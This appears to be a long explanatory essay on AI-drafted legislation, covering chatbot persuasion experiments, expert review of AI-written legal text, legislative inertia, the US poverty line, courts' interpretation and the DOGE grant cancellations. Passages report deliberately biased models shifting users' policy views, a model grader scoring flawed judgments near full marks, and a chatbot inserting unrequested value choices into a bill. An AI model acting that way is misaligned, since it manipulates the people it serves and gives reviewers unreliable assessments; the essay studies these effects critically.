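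| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All but the last figure are too large to be plausibly due to chance. People moved this far after a few messages, even though they had already committed to an allocation of their own. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. That is probably a good habit, but Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't fully protect against the AI's influence.

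Noticing the bias did not seem to help either. Of the people who talked to a biased model, 54 percent recognized the bias, and their views shifted about as much as the others' did, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. People who said they knew more about AI than average were slightly less affected, at least on some questions.

The three versions of the model used much the same persuasion techniques but focused on different considerations. The conservative version emphasized the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal version emphasized equity and vulnerable residents. The written justification that comes with an AI-drafted bill could influence its readers in the same way, even if none of its sentences is false or one-sided.

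The researchers deliberately biased these models, which is unlikely to happen with a council's chatbot. But in a separate task, the neutral version also changed people's views. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics, including two that liberals tend to support: multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. Both Democrats and Republicans became more liberal on these topics.

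### Can these volunteers stand in for legislators?

They are a reasonable stand-in for a junior staffer or part-time councillor who drafts alone with a chatbot on an unfamiliar subject, but a poor one for a committee lawyer. Professional reviewers have training, colleagues and a reputation to protect, and legislators have party positions and lobbyists to remind them which views they are expected to hold. The effect on both groups would probably be much smaller in a well-known dispute such as rent control.

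In another respect, the experiments may underestimate the problem. The researchers asked every participant for an opinion on the exact question at issue. A reviewer reading a 40-page bill may never consider who should bear the loss if a bank fails, so she may have no opinion for the draft to shift.

Some of the people in these experiments would have defended the opposite view if the researchers had assigned them a different assistant. A sponsor may likewise come to agree with an AI-written rule and defend it sincerely without having chosen it over the alternatives, so asking sponsors afterwards whether they wanted a provision is a weak test. Rosário liked the 30-day limit and said so, but there is no way to know whether he would have liked 20 days just as much.

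### Expert readers and fluent text

The Polish study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. One part required writing a judgment in an invented case. The official examining committee, made up of experienced Chamber members and judges, marked the results by its usual standards.

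The AI-written judgments looked formally correct, and even the committee initially thought they were legally valid. The paper mentions this impression but does not measure it, so it is unclear how long it lasted or how many examiners had it. On closer reading, the committee found irrelevant or nonexistent provisions and incoherent reasoning. One judge said of GPT-4.1's text that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a Polish model, 8. All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions.

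The examiners' careful reading worked, which is mostly good news about expert review. But they had a marking scheme, a correct legal analysis to compare with, and a duty to grade every part of the text. A lawyer reviewing a deposit bill has no correct answer to compare with on the burden of proof. Current models would also probably make fewer legal errors than these three did, so a reviewer today would have fewer signs that a text needs a second look.

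Using a second model as the reviewer did not help. The researchers gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis and asked it to grade the same three judgments. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, with nearly full marks for the legal provisions on which the committee had given zero. A newer model would probably do better at this too, but the result is a reason to test an AI reviewer before relying on it.

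Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that researchers ask trained people and language models to look for errors in draft legislation, then compare the results. The same test could measure whether reviewers notice value choices. Researchers would plant wrong citations in a set of bills, along with changes such as replacing "proves" with "alleges", and count how many of each the reviewers questioned.

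### Do many chances to edit solve the problem?

The best reason not to worry is that many people review a bill. Ryan Calo told McQue that senior staff vet the interns' first drafts, and then the members do. Several of the experts McQue interviewed also said there are plenty of chances to edit. On this view, a model replaces the most junior person in the process, and the safeguards that catch an intern's mistakes will catch the model's.

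Successive reviews can catch most errors in a draft. If four people review it in turn and each catches half of the wrong citations that reach them, only one in sixteen will survive. But if only one of the four thinks about who should have to prove what, and that person catches half of the doubtful choices, the other half will survive. Adding more reviewers who check citations will not change that. In Porto Alegre, ChatGPT's four additions remained in the water-meter bill after every review.

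Reviewers sometimes change value choices, as Arizona's legislators did when they revised the deepfake bill in ways that mattered to publishers and online platforms. Review probably works best when someone with a stake in the outcome is watching.

An intern also differs from a model in ways that affect the reviewer. An intern can explain that the 30 days came from another state's law, and the supervisor can ask why that state chose it. A model will give a reason if asked, but the reason may have had nothing to do with how it produced the text. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs an AI consultancy, put this a little too strongly when she told McQue that an AI cannot explain why it chose its words. Interns also tend to show when they are unsure. Coglianese worries that policymakers may be "seduced" by the speed and polish of AI text, which does not sufficiently show its uncertainty.

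TaxProf Blog points out that AI can produce huge amounts of text while human experts can review only about as much as before, so each page will get less attention unless legislatures hire more reviewers. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told McQue that policy staff also fear lobbyists will draft amendments with AI and hand them straight to a committee chair, without any legislative lawyer reading them. She knew of no case in which this had happened.

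The US Transportation Department's plan is a harder test, because it would leave the remaining reviewers to proofread, which means looking for mistakes. If a draft allows one pipeline leak per thousand miles each year, a proofreader will check that the figure matches the one in the preamble, and it will, because the same model wrote both. Someone has to be assigned to ask whether one leak is too many, and a department in a hurry will be tempted to skip that question.

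The White House and the public would still see such a rule. But Calo fears that AI-written comments will flood agencies and that officials will stop paying attention to any of them, including those from people the rule would affect. Well-funded groups have other ways to be heard. A pipeline company's lawyers will read every line of a draft pipeline rule and tell the agency which figures would cost too much. The people who live near the pipe are much less likely to know that the rule exists.

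## Why are value choices hard to change once they are enacted?

Once a clause becomes law, the burden of winning enough votes shifts from its supporters to those who want to change it. In Porto Alegre, for example, the 30-day limit for replacing a stolen water meter stays in force if the council does nothing, so nobody has to defend it. This is the simplest source of legislative inertia, and several others add to it.

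### What keeps an enacted rule in place

In the US Congress, a change to a law fails if the House, the Senate or the President rejects it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the President. A majority that dislikes a rule also has to find time to change it. Congress enacted fewer than 300 of the more than 10,000 bills introduced in 2023–24. A correction to a deposit clause would have to compete with other bills for time or be added to a larger one.

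Meanwhile, people adapt to the rule. Landlords print leases with the 30-day deadline, software companies build it into their products, and tenants learn when to complain. A change to 21 days would inconvenience all of them, including those who would have preferred 21 days at the start.

Jordan Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that new laws also often create groups with a stake in keeping them. Repeal would take a lot from each member of such a group and give a little to everyone else, so the group fights harder to keep the law than others fight to repeal it. One of Ragusa's examples is the chipmaker Intel, which stood to receive an estimated $8.5 billion under a 2022 law on semiconductor manufacturing.

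The same thing can happen with a rule that no group requested. The invented deposit clause gives unclaimed deposits to the landlord after a year. Perhaps no landlord asked for that, but after ten years a company with thousands of flats would have the money in its budget and would notice a bill that took it away. The tenants who forgot their deposits would not lobby for the bill.

Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, another political scientist, sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types, including new laws, amendments and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after they accounted for other features of the bills. This is partly because a repeal has a known result, a return to the old law, so its sponsors have little to trade for votes. Ragusa also thinks parties defend their laws as part of their brand, whether or not the laws work well.

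These findings probably overstate how hard it is to change a single clause. In 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, they failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but cut its penalty for being uninsured to $0. Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law with large clean-energy subsidies, had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024. In July 2025 that Congress ended many of the subsidies early but did not repeal the act.

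### How a rule can outlast a majority that dislikes it

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains gridlock without relying on lobbyists or a lack of time. The deciding vote in his theory is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a president's veto, rather than the one that gives a bill a simple majority. In a filibuster, senators block a bill by prolonging debate.

Suppose legislators disagree about how strongly the law should protect tenants, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own position. The median legislator, with equal numbers of colleagues on either side, is at 50. The President is at 20 and will veto most increases in protection. To override a veto, supporters need every legislator from 100 down to one at 35. To end a filibuster against a cut, supporters of the cut need every senator from 0 up to one at 60.

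If the law is now at 42, a majority wants to move it to 50. The President vetoes the bill, and the legislator at 35 refuses to override the veto because 42 is closer to 35 than 50 is, so the law stays at 42. The table shows what the median legislator can achieve from other starting points.

| Existing law | Best the median can get | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | Nobody: the legislator at 35 prefers 50 to 10 |
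| 30 | 40 | The legislator at 35, who rejects anything above 40 |
| 42 | 42 | The legislator at 35, who rejects any increase |
| 55 | 55 | The senator at 60, who rejects any cut |
| 65 | 55 | The senator at 60, who rejects anything below 55 |
| 80 | 50 | Nobody: the senator at 60 prefers 50 to 80 |

No law between 35 and 60 can move. Below 35, the limit works as it did for the councillor voting on the late-return penalty, so a law at *q* can rise only as far as 70 − *q* or 50, whichever is lower. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, moderate laws are hard to move, but the changes that do happen are often large.

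This also makes choices that nobody made deliberately hard to change. Suppose the old law is at 10 and a model drafts a bill that happens to set protection at 42. An amendment could have raised the bill to 50, and the legislator at 35 would still have preferred it to the old law. But nobody reads the bill carefully enough to notice, and it passes at 42. The next year the same majority, facing the same President, can no longer get 50, because the legislator at 35 prefers 42. The majority can regain those eight points only if an election shifts the positions of the people who can block the change.

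A more extreme bill would have been easier to correct. If it had passed at 15, the legislator at 35 would have accepted a later change all the way to 50, because 50 is closer to 35 than 15 is. Language models tend to write middle-of-the-road provisions, so the choices that go unnoticed in their drafts may often fall in the range where laws are hard to change. This is only a guess, because the range depends on the subject and the legislature.

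The model simplifies Congress by putting each dispute on a single line and ignoring deals in which members accept a loss on deposits in return for a gain on roads. Tests against congressional records have given it mixed support, but it fits some episodes well. The MIT lecture uses family leave as an example of gridlock. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and a similar bill became law within weeks of Bill Clinton taking office in 1993.

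Legislatures where fewer people can block a bill should have less of this problem. In a city council that decides by simple majority, with no mayoral veto, nothing prevents the move from 42 to 50. Porto Alegre is in between, because changing its water code takes 19 votes. If only 25 councillors turn up, any seven of them can stop a change that the other 18 want.

### Path dependence, and why persistence proves little

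In the pivotal-politics model, a law's age does not affect how hard it is to change. Under path dependence, by contrast, an early choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt over time, so the choice persists even when nobody would make it afresh. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, links this to "increasing returns", where each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive.

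Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 50 to 67 percent. A red ball added when the urn already holds 500 of each colour raises the chance only to 50.05 percent. The final mix could be almost anything, but the chance results of the first few draws largely determine it.

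The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce this pattern in technology, and Pierson finds them in politics too. They are high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and a wish to back the option others will probably choose. A deposit law could have all four. A city that sets up an office to hold deposits would have to spend money again to set up another system. Its staff get better at running the office, and local banks design accounts to match. Landlords who expect the system to last stop arguing against it. Court rulings on the law's wording also make it harder to change.

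Pierson also argues that mistakes are harder to correct in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but tenants can't easily switch to a different deposit law. Changing a law can hurt politicians now, while the benefit may arrive under their successors. In a remark Pierson quotes, Ronald Reagan's budget director reportedly said in 1981 that he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Some legislators also make their laws hard to change in order to bind rivals who may win the next election.

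The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence matters much. They argue that a result that later looks bad should not count as inefficient if people chose as well as they could with the information they had, because it was unavoidable. They think avoidable mistakes matter more but should be rare, since investors have good reasons to avoid them. Pierson replies that their argument depends on markets and has little force in politics.

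This argument is especially weak for a provision nobody requested. Anyone could have asked the sponsor, with almost no effort, whether 30 days was the right limit. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that avoidable mistakes of this kind are important, and no investor stood to profit from catching this one.

A simpler objection is that a rule may last because it works, or because hardly anyone cares about it. Pierson warns against assuming that a rule lasts because it works, since a rule that serves a purpose today may have begun by accident, and he recommends studying its history. But a rule that began by accident may still be a good one.

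When Porto Alegre's council amended other parts of its water code in December 2023, it could have changed the 30-day limit by adding one line, so the difficulty of amending the law doesn't explain why the limit survived that revision. Either the councillors were content with it or they did not think about it, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the text of the law.

### How long laws last

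The best-known studies cover major US laws. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched newspapers and historical reference works for important repeals between 1877 and 2012 and found 89, little more than one per two-year Congress. They then estimated what makes a repeal more likely using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

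Party politics had the largest effect on whether Congress repealed a law. Repeals were most likely when a united party took power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1995. For that Congress, the model in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent. Tax laws and wartime laws were also more likely to be repealed. Ragusa reports little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix defective policies.

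The risk of repeal also changes with a law's age. An earlier LegBranch post, *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*, reports that the risk for landmark laws rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis's study of government agencies, offers a possible reason. In their model, politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk is low at first, rises and later falls, whereas the conventional view was that agencies become safer as they age. By the same reasoning, the risk of repeal might never rise for a clause that nobody is watching.

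William Howell and Christopher Berry studied all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found remarkably high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The rates were higher when control of Congress changed parties. Howell rejected the common assumption that laws are basically immortal once they pass. But a program needs money every year, which forces someone to look at it. A rule on who must prove damage to a flat costs the government almost nothing and never appears in a budget, so it doesn't get that yearly review.

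Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant US laws last longer in their original form when a strong, unified coalition wrote them. Congress was more likely to amend laws that came out of divided government or disagreement between the House and the Senate, presumably because the losing side still wanted what it had given up.

Evidence from Europe only partly fits this pattern. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, followed laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. By the end of 2012, parliaments had amended 591 of the 2,660 laws in the broadest analysis, or 22 percent. The long-run share must be higher, because the study could follow the newest laws for only a few months. Stronger majorities tended to make less durable laws, perhaps because a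 government that can pass a law easily can also revise it easily.

The risk of a first amendment was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then dropped steeply, whereas earlier US research put the turning point at around ten years. In any given month, an unamended British law was more than twice as likely to be amended as one from the other three countries. All four countries have parliamentary governments, so the number of bodies that must agree can't fully explain the difference.

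Applying these figures to a single value choice is risky because they count a law as changed if parliament alters any part of it. A long statute could be amended every year while its burden of proof stays the same for decades. By this measure, Porto Alegre's water code has changed since the meter law, though the model's four additions have not. The studies also focus on national legislatures, while much of the law that a busy council would have a chatbot draft is local.

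### The US poverty line

The US government still uses a figure from the early 1960s to help decide who counts as poor. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, worked it out to compare the risk of poverty among different kinds of families. There was no agreed list of what a family needs, but the Department of Agriculture had priced several diets. Orshansky took the cheapest, which the department had designed for temporary or emergency use. A 1955 survey showed that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she multiplied the cost of the diet by three. For a family of four in 1963, the result was about $3,100 a year.

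The calculation was sensible for its purpose, and Orshansky published her reasoning. She presented the figure as a measure of how much income is too little, a more modest claim than how much is enough. In 1965 the office running President Johnson's antipoverty programs adopted her poverty lines as a working definition. In August 1969 the White House's Bureau of the Budget, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), made a revised version the government's official statistical definition.

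The official U.S. poverty line contains several contested value judgments. The line is the same in Manhattan as in rural Mississippi, so two families with equal incomes are treated alike even if one pays three times the rent. The government compares the line with cash income before tax, so food stamps, housing assistance and tax credits don't officially lift anyone out of poverty. A family just above the line doesn't count as poor, even if it spends most of its pay on childcare.

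The most important choice was how to update the poverty line. In 1968 the Social Security Administration wanted to raise it to reflect the rise in general living standards, and the Bureau of the Budget refused. From 1969 the line rose only with consumer prices. The decision was deliberate, but its effect grew for decades after the people who made it had left. The line for a family of four was about half the median family income in 1963 and is less than a third of it now. Food has also fallen to about an eighth of average household spending, so repeating Orshansky's calculation today would mean multiplying the cost of food by about eight.

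People have tried to change the official poverty measure several times. A National Academy of Sciences panel recommended a new one in 1995, based on the cost of food, clothing and shelter, with adjustments for local housing costs and non-cash benefits. In 2011 the Census Bureau began publishing a Supplemental Poverty Measure along those lines, but the official measure stayed in place. In 2019 OMB asked for comments on using a different inflation index, which could have made the poverty line rise more slowly, but did not adopt one. A second National Academies panel recommended in 2023 that a revised supplemental measure become the country's main poverty statistic.

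The official poverty line was still in place when the Census Bureau published its figures for 2024, which put the poverty rate at 10.6 percent on the official measure and 12.9 percent on the supplemental one. The gap was much wider for children in 2021, when the government temporarily expanded tax credits for families. Child poverty that year was 15.3 percent on the official measure and 5.2 percent on the supplemental one, so anyone who relied on the official figure would have missed most of the policy's effect.

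OMB could replace the statistical definition of poverty without a vote in Congress, so the number of bodies that must agree explains little about why it has lasted. Federal law ties the poverty guidelines, a simplified version of the line that many programs use to decide who qualifies, to the official definition. The Affordable Care Act, for example, lets states offer Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty level, which was about $21,600 for a person living alone in 2025. Disputes about the definition become disputes about the budget, because raising the line would add people to such programs and cost billions, while lowering it would take benefits away from people who have them.

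Critics of the poverty line also disagree about which way to move it. Some think it is too low for modern life, while others think the official rate exaggerates poverty because it ignores much government help. Even if most experts dislike the measure, there may be no majority for any particular replacement. The current measure also has advantages, since it is simple and allows comparisons back to 1959.

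The poverty line is a good example of a value choice that became hard to change, though people did make the choices behind it. Orshansky chose the multiplier, officials chose the price index, and Congress chose to build programs on the result. But nobody seems to have decided that three times the cost of a cheap emergency diet from around 1960 should help determine who gets health insurance sixty years later.

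### Does it matter that a machine wrote the clause?

The rules for changing a law are the same whether an AI or a person drafted it. A legislator who blocks a change to an AI-written clause will do so for the same reason as if a lawyer had written it, and landlords who receive a windfall from a law will defend it whoever drafted it. Most of the reasons AI-drafted laws are hard to change therefore apply to other laws too.

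Value choices drafted by AI may be a little harder to change than those made by people. When reformers attacked the poverty line, they could go to Orshansky's articles, find the one-third share and show that it was out of date. Nobody can do this with the 30-day limit in Porto Alegre, because there is no calculation behind it. A later council might keep the limit because it assumes an earlier one had a reason for it.

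AI-drafted laws may also come with more polished impact assessments, which are official studies of a proposal's likely effects. Brenner and Fazekas found that laws with an impact assessment were amended at a rate 32 to 42 percent lower than laws without one. They can't show that the assessments caused the difference, and their measure treats thorough and very simple assessments alike. But they suggest that an assessment may protect a law partly by making the process look technical and nonpolitical. If so, a model that can produce a plausible assessment in minutes could give that protection to choices that no one had studied.

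It may matter more that people never fought over the clause. Repeals tend to come from parties that want to reverse old defeats, and they are unlikely to target a provision that nobody noticed. A clause that a person copied without thinking is just as likely to escape repeal, so AI would add to this effect mainly by making it easier to write laws faster than people can argue about them.

Other effects make these choices easier to change. No party has its reputation tied to a rule it did not know it had passed, so legislators may give it up easily once someone objects. A sponsor can also blame the chatbot. João Bosco Vaz, the Porto Alegre councillor, wanted to revoke the water-meter law as soon as he learned that Rosário had used a chatbot to write it, but the council kept it. Models could also make corrections easier to draft.

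It is too early to measure which effects are stronger. The water-meter law is three years old, so it has passed the age at which European laws run the highest risk of a first amendment. Arizona's deepfake definition dates from 2024, and if it follows the pattern of major US laws, its risk of repeal will not peak until about 2034. A fair test would follow AI-drafted clauses and similar human-drafted ones for at least a decade and count the attempts to amend each one. Without that count, a clause that is hard to change would look the same as one that nobody has tried to change.

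## What do courts do with text that a machine drafted?

Courts can change a clause's effect even if no legislature amends it, because they decide what its words mean. A court that interprets a clause usually makes it harder to change. A court can also strike down a regulation if the agency that issued it did not give adequate reasons. This power covers much less law than interpretation does, because US courts require reasons from agencies but hardly ever from legislatures.

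### How a court's reading becomes part of the law

Suppose the invented deposit clause is in force, and a landlord keeps $400 for a scratched floor. His only evidence is a photograph he took after the tenant left. The clause requires him to prove damage but doesn't define proof. If an appeals court accepts the photograph, the courts below it must do the same, and later judges will cite the ruling instead of reconsidering the question. Landlords will start taking photographs and stop inspecting flats before tenants move in. Early rulings therefore matter most, as early draws do in Pierson's urn example. They may also favour landlords, because a company with thousands of flats can settle the cases it expects to lose and appeal one it expects to win.

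The US Supreme Court is slower to overturn its readings of statutes than its readings of the Constitution. In Kimble v. Marvel (2015), the inventor of a Spider-Man toy asked it to overrule a 1964 decision that stopped patent holders from collecting royalties after a patent expired. The Court refused despite the decision's many critics, partly because people who dislike a reading of a statute can ask Congress to change the statute. In 2024 the Court abandoned a 40-year-old doctrine that made judges defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, but it left standing the earlier rulings based on that doctrine.

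Lower courts have even less freedom, as McMahon (2026) explained in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government argued that two emergency orders from 2025 had taken cases like this one away from ordinary federal courts. McMahon, a trial judge in New York, followed a 1988 decision instead, because a lower court must apply the Supreme Court precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions seem to reject its reasoning, and leave the Supreme Court to overrule it.

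Congress sometimes reverses a court's reading of a law. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a tyre factory, had complained about unequal pay too late, because the 180-day limit ran from her employer's original pay decisions. A bill to reverse the ruling failed in the Senate in 2008. Congress passed one in January 2009, after an election had changed the Senate and the presidency.

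The pivotal-politics model would predict that delay. In the earlier example, Congress could not change any law between 35 and 60 on the scale of tenant protection. Suppose a law at 42 contains a vague word, and the Court's reading of it raises the protection to 55. A majority would like to bring it down to 50, but the senator at 60 blocks the change because 55 is closer to the senator's own position. The Court's reason for leaving its statutory rulings alone is therefore weakest for moderate laws, which Congress has the most trouble correcting.

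However, precedent fixes the meaning of a clause only if somebody sues, and few people will pay for an appeal over a stolen water meter. A single ruling also carries less weight in Brazil than in the US. In Brazil's civil-law tradition, the statute is the main authority and a judgment normally binds only the parties. Brazil has moved partway toward the US system. Since 2004 its Supreme Federal Court has been able to issue binding summaries of its case law, and the 2015 code of civil procedure requires judges to follow certain other rulings, including a state court's decision on a question that recurs in many cases. The courts might therefore settle what "immediately" means in Porto Alegre's reporting rule if hundreds of households sued over it, but not if only one did.

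### What if no legislator meant anything by a clause?

Textualist judges interpret a law by its words alone, asking what an ordinary reader would have understood them to mean when the law passed. To them, it doesn't matter whether a sponsor, a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote the first draft, because the legislature voted for the text.

Other judges ask what the legislature was trying to achieve. Brazilian judges must do this to some extent, because a 1942 decree-law tells them to consider the social ends a law serves. For the household that returns after three weeks to find its meter gone, "immediately" could be counted from the theft or from its discovery. Although a machine drafted the text, Rosário did have a purpose, which was to spare theft victims the cost. A judge who looked to that purpose would probably count from the discovery, and that reading would probably suit Rosário.

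The same method works badly for the negligence charge. The aim of sparing victims favors a lenient definition of "adequate" security measures, while the aim of making people protect their meters favors a strict one. Only the second aim appears in the law's explanatory statement as the reason for the charge, and ChatGPT wrote that passage. A judge who relied on it would be using a reason ChatGPT wrote to decide the scope of an exception ChatGPT also wrote. However, the council's drafting section changed "may charge" to "shall charge only", which is some evidence that a person wanted to keep the exception narrow.

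In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) consider the more basic problem of whether such a clause can be law at all. Many legal philosophers think that making law requires intention. Joseph Raz held that an authority makes law only by expressing an intention to make that law, and that interpreters should look for what the makers intended. Other theorists go further and argue that words have no meaning without an author who meant something by them. On that view, a clause written by ChatGPT has no meaning for a judge to interpret.

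Rabanos and Spaić separate the intention to make a law from the intention behind its particular words. They think Rosário had only the first, because he wrote the prompt and the model wrote the content. One solution would be to attribute the user's intention to the model's text, but a one-sentence prompt doesn't address most of what the model wrote. Rabanos and Spaić prefer to give up the idea that law needs an author's intention.

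Rabanos and Spaić draw on two theorists for support. Karl Olivecrona, a Swedish legal philosopher, argued that a text functions as law because it went through the right procedure and was labelled "law", whatever its authors wanted. Francesca Poggi argues that members of a legislature share an intention to approve a text, but not an intention to give it a particular meaning. If she is right, statutes written by people also lack a shared intended meaning. Rabanos and Spaić also imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules in the woods and governs itself by them. One member discovers that a thousand cats typed the text at random while a person kept the sensible parts, and he announces that the tribe has no law. They think he is wrong, because the tribe uses the book as law.

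This argument is convincing on whether AI-drafted clauses are law, but less convincing in its claim that nobody intended the words in Porto Alegre. People can adopt words they did not write, as they do when they sign a printed lease. Rosário read the 30-day limit and liked it, and the council's lawyers chose "user" and "shall charge only" themselves, so the law has more human intention in it than Rabanos and Spaić acknowledge.

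Their solution also has a drawback, because readers must supply whatever meaning the author did not. Rabanos and Spaić accept that the content may seem unbearably indeterminate, but reply that judges already choose among possible meanings. If so, a judge eventually decides how well a household must protect its meter, but that judge has only one household and one theft to consider and cannot hold a public hearing on what the rule should cost.

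### Asking a language model what the words mean

Some judges have begun to ask chatbots what words ordinarily mean. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, was considering whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer was that landscaping alters the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and can include adding paths, fences, water features "and other elements". Newsom described this in a separate opinion, but the answer did not affect who won because the court decided the case on another ground.

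*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) summarizes Newsom's arguments for and against the method. Models learn from huge amounts of everyday writing, which is a good source for ordinary meaning. Judges who consult dictionaries rarely explain why they chose one definition over another, whereas Newsom published his questions and the answers and recommended that others do the same. Surveys have found that dictionaries don't always match how ordinary people understand legal texts, but a judge cannot run a survey for every case.

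A model may miss the usage of people who write little online. In some regions a "toboggan" is a knitted hat, but when Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word, it mentioned only the sled. Lawyers could also rephrase a question until they got the answer they wanted. Newsom also considered whether litigants, particularly AI companies, might corrupt a model's training data, but the size of the data makes this hard.

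Using a model to interpret a law raises a new difficulty when a model also wrote the law. Arizona's definition of a digital impersonation covers recordings made with "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques", a phrase that ChatGPT very probably wrote. Suppose a campaign splices a candidate's speech with ordinary editing software that uses AI to smooth the joins, and a judge asks ChatGPT whether the definition covers the clip. The definition and its interpretation would then both come from models trained on much the same text.

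Asking a model what the text means may be harmless when the meaning is common knowledge. If a model chose a phrase because writers on the subject often use it, a model should also be good at explaining how they use it. But people mostly go to court over borderline cases, which the usual texts don't discuss, and the model will give an answer anyway. Its answer may also reflect usage from after the law passed. When the Supreme Court ruled on service advisors in 2018, it used dictionaries from around 1974, but a judge interpreting a 2024 law in 2040 cannot easily remove the influence of later writing from a model.

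Corbo also raises a concern from research on what he calls algorithmic monoculture. If everyone relies on the same system, decisions overall can get worse even if that system is more accurate than any alternative, because everyone makes the same mistakes. Judges who use different dictionaries sometimes reach conflicting results, so a higher court can see that a word is unclear. If they all asked one chatbot, they might agree on a doubtful reading, and nobody would have a reason to review it. Asking several models would help only where the models disagree.

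Systems that help judges interpret the law count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, and its preamble says that people must make the final decision. A judge could still sincerely agree with the system's interpretation.

### Agencies must give reasons

US courts generally uphold an ordinary statute if anyone can think of a legitimate reason for it, even if the legislature never gave that reason or had it in mind. A 30-day deposit deadline would easily pass this test even if a chatbot had picked the number.

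Federal agencies face a stricter test under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how they make rules and decisions. A court can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency failed to consider the relevant evidence or to explain how it got from the evidence to its choice. Lawyers call this the duty of reasoned decision-making. The court must judge the action by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later.

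The duty also applies to repeals. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's withdrawal of a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had explained why automatic seatbelts might not work, but not why it had rejected the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. A court can therefore ask an agency why it chose one rule over another, which many reviewers of a draft don't think to ask.

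More recently, a federal judge rejected the Transportation Department's attempt to withdraw from its agreement with New York on the city's congestion charge. The department had not engaged with the evidence in the record and had offered only "conclusory statements", according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). The decision concerned an agreement, not a regulation, but the standard is the same.

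Former federal officials think AI could make this duty harder to meet, and warn that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026, quoting an August Bloomberg report). One computing expert said it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026) similarly reports growing concern that agency decisions will become harder to explain and defend.

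The risk depends on what the model does. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. If the tool misreads significant objections as support, the agency may fail to answer them, which is a common reason agencies lose in court. If a model only drafts the text, officials can still work out their own reasons for the rule and publish them.

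Agencies can also publish the model's reasons. A court examines the explanation in the preamble, not what the staff thought. Suppose a model drafts a rule that allows one pipeline leak per thousand miles each year, and explains well why a limit of half a leak would cost too much. If the figures are right, the rule may well survive, even though nobody at the agency compared the two limits.

Some agencies may have further weakened the link between decisions and reasons. In discussing SweetREX, a tool that the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used, the Center for Progressive Reform describes AI recommendations that were presumed correct, with staff required to justify any disagreement in writing. Under such a process, staff record their reasons when they reject the model's advice but may not when they all accept it.

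### The ChatGPT grants ruling

The most relevant ruling so far is McMahon's, from May 2026, though it concerned grants rather than regulations. In April 2025 DOGE staff cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The Trump administration wanted to stop funding work associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

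The agency's staff had already sorted the grants and marked some as unrelated to DEI. Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He limited each answer to 120 characters. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The model answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit and for a scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI.

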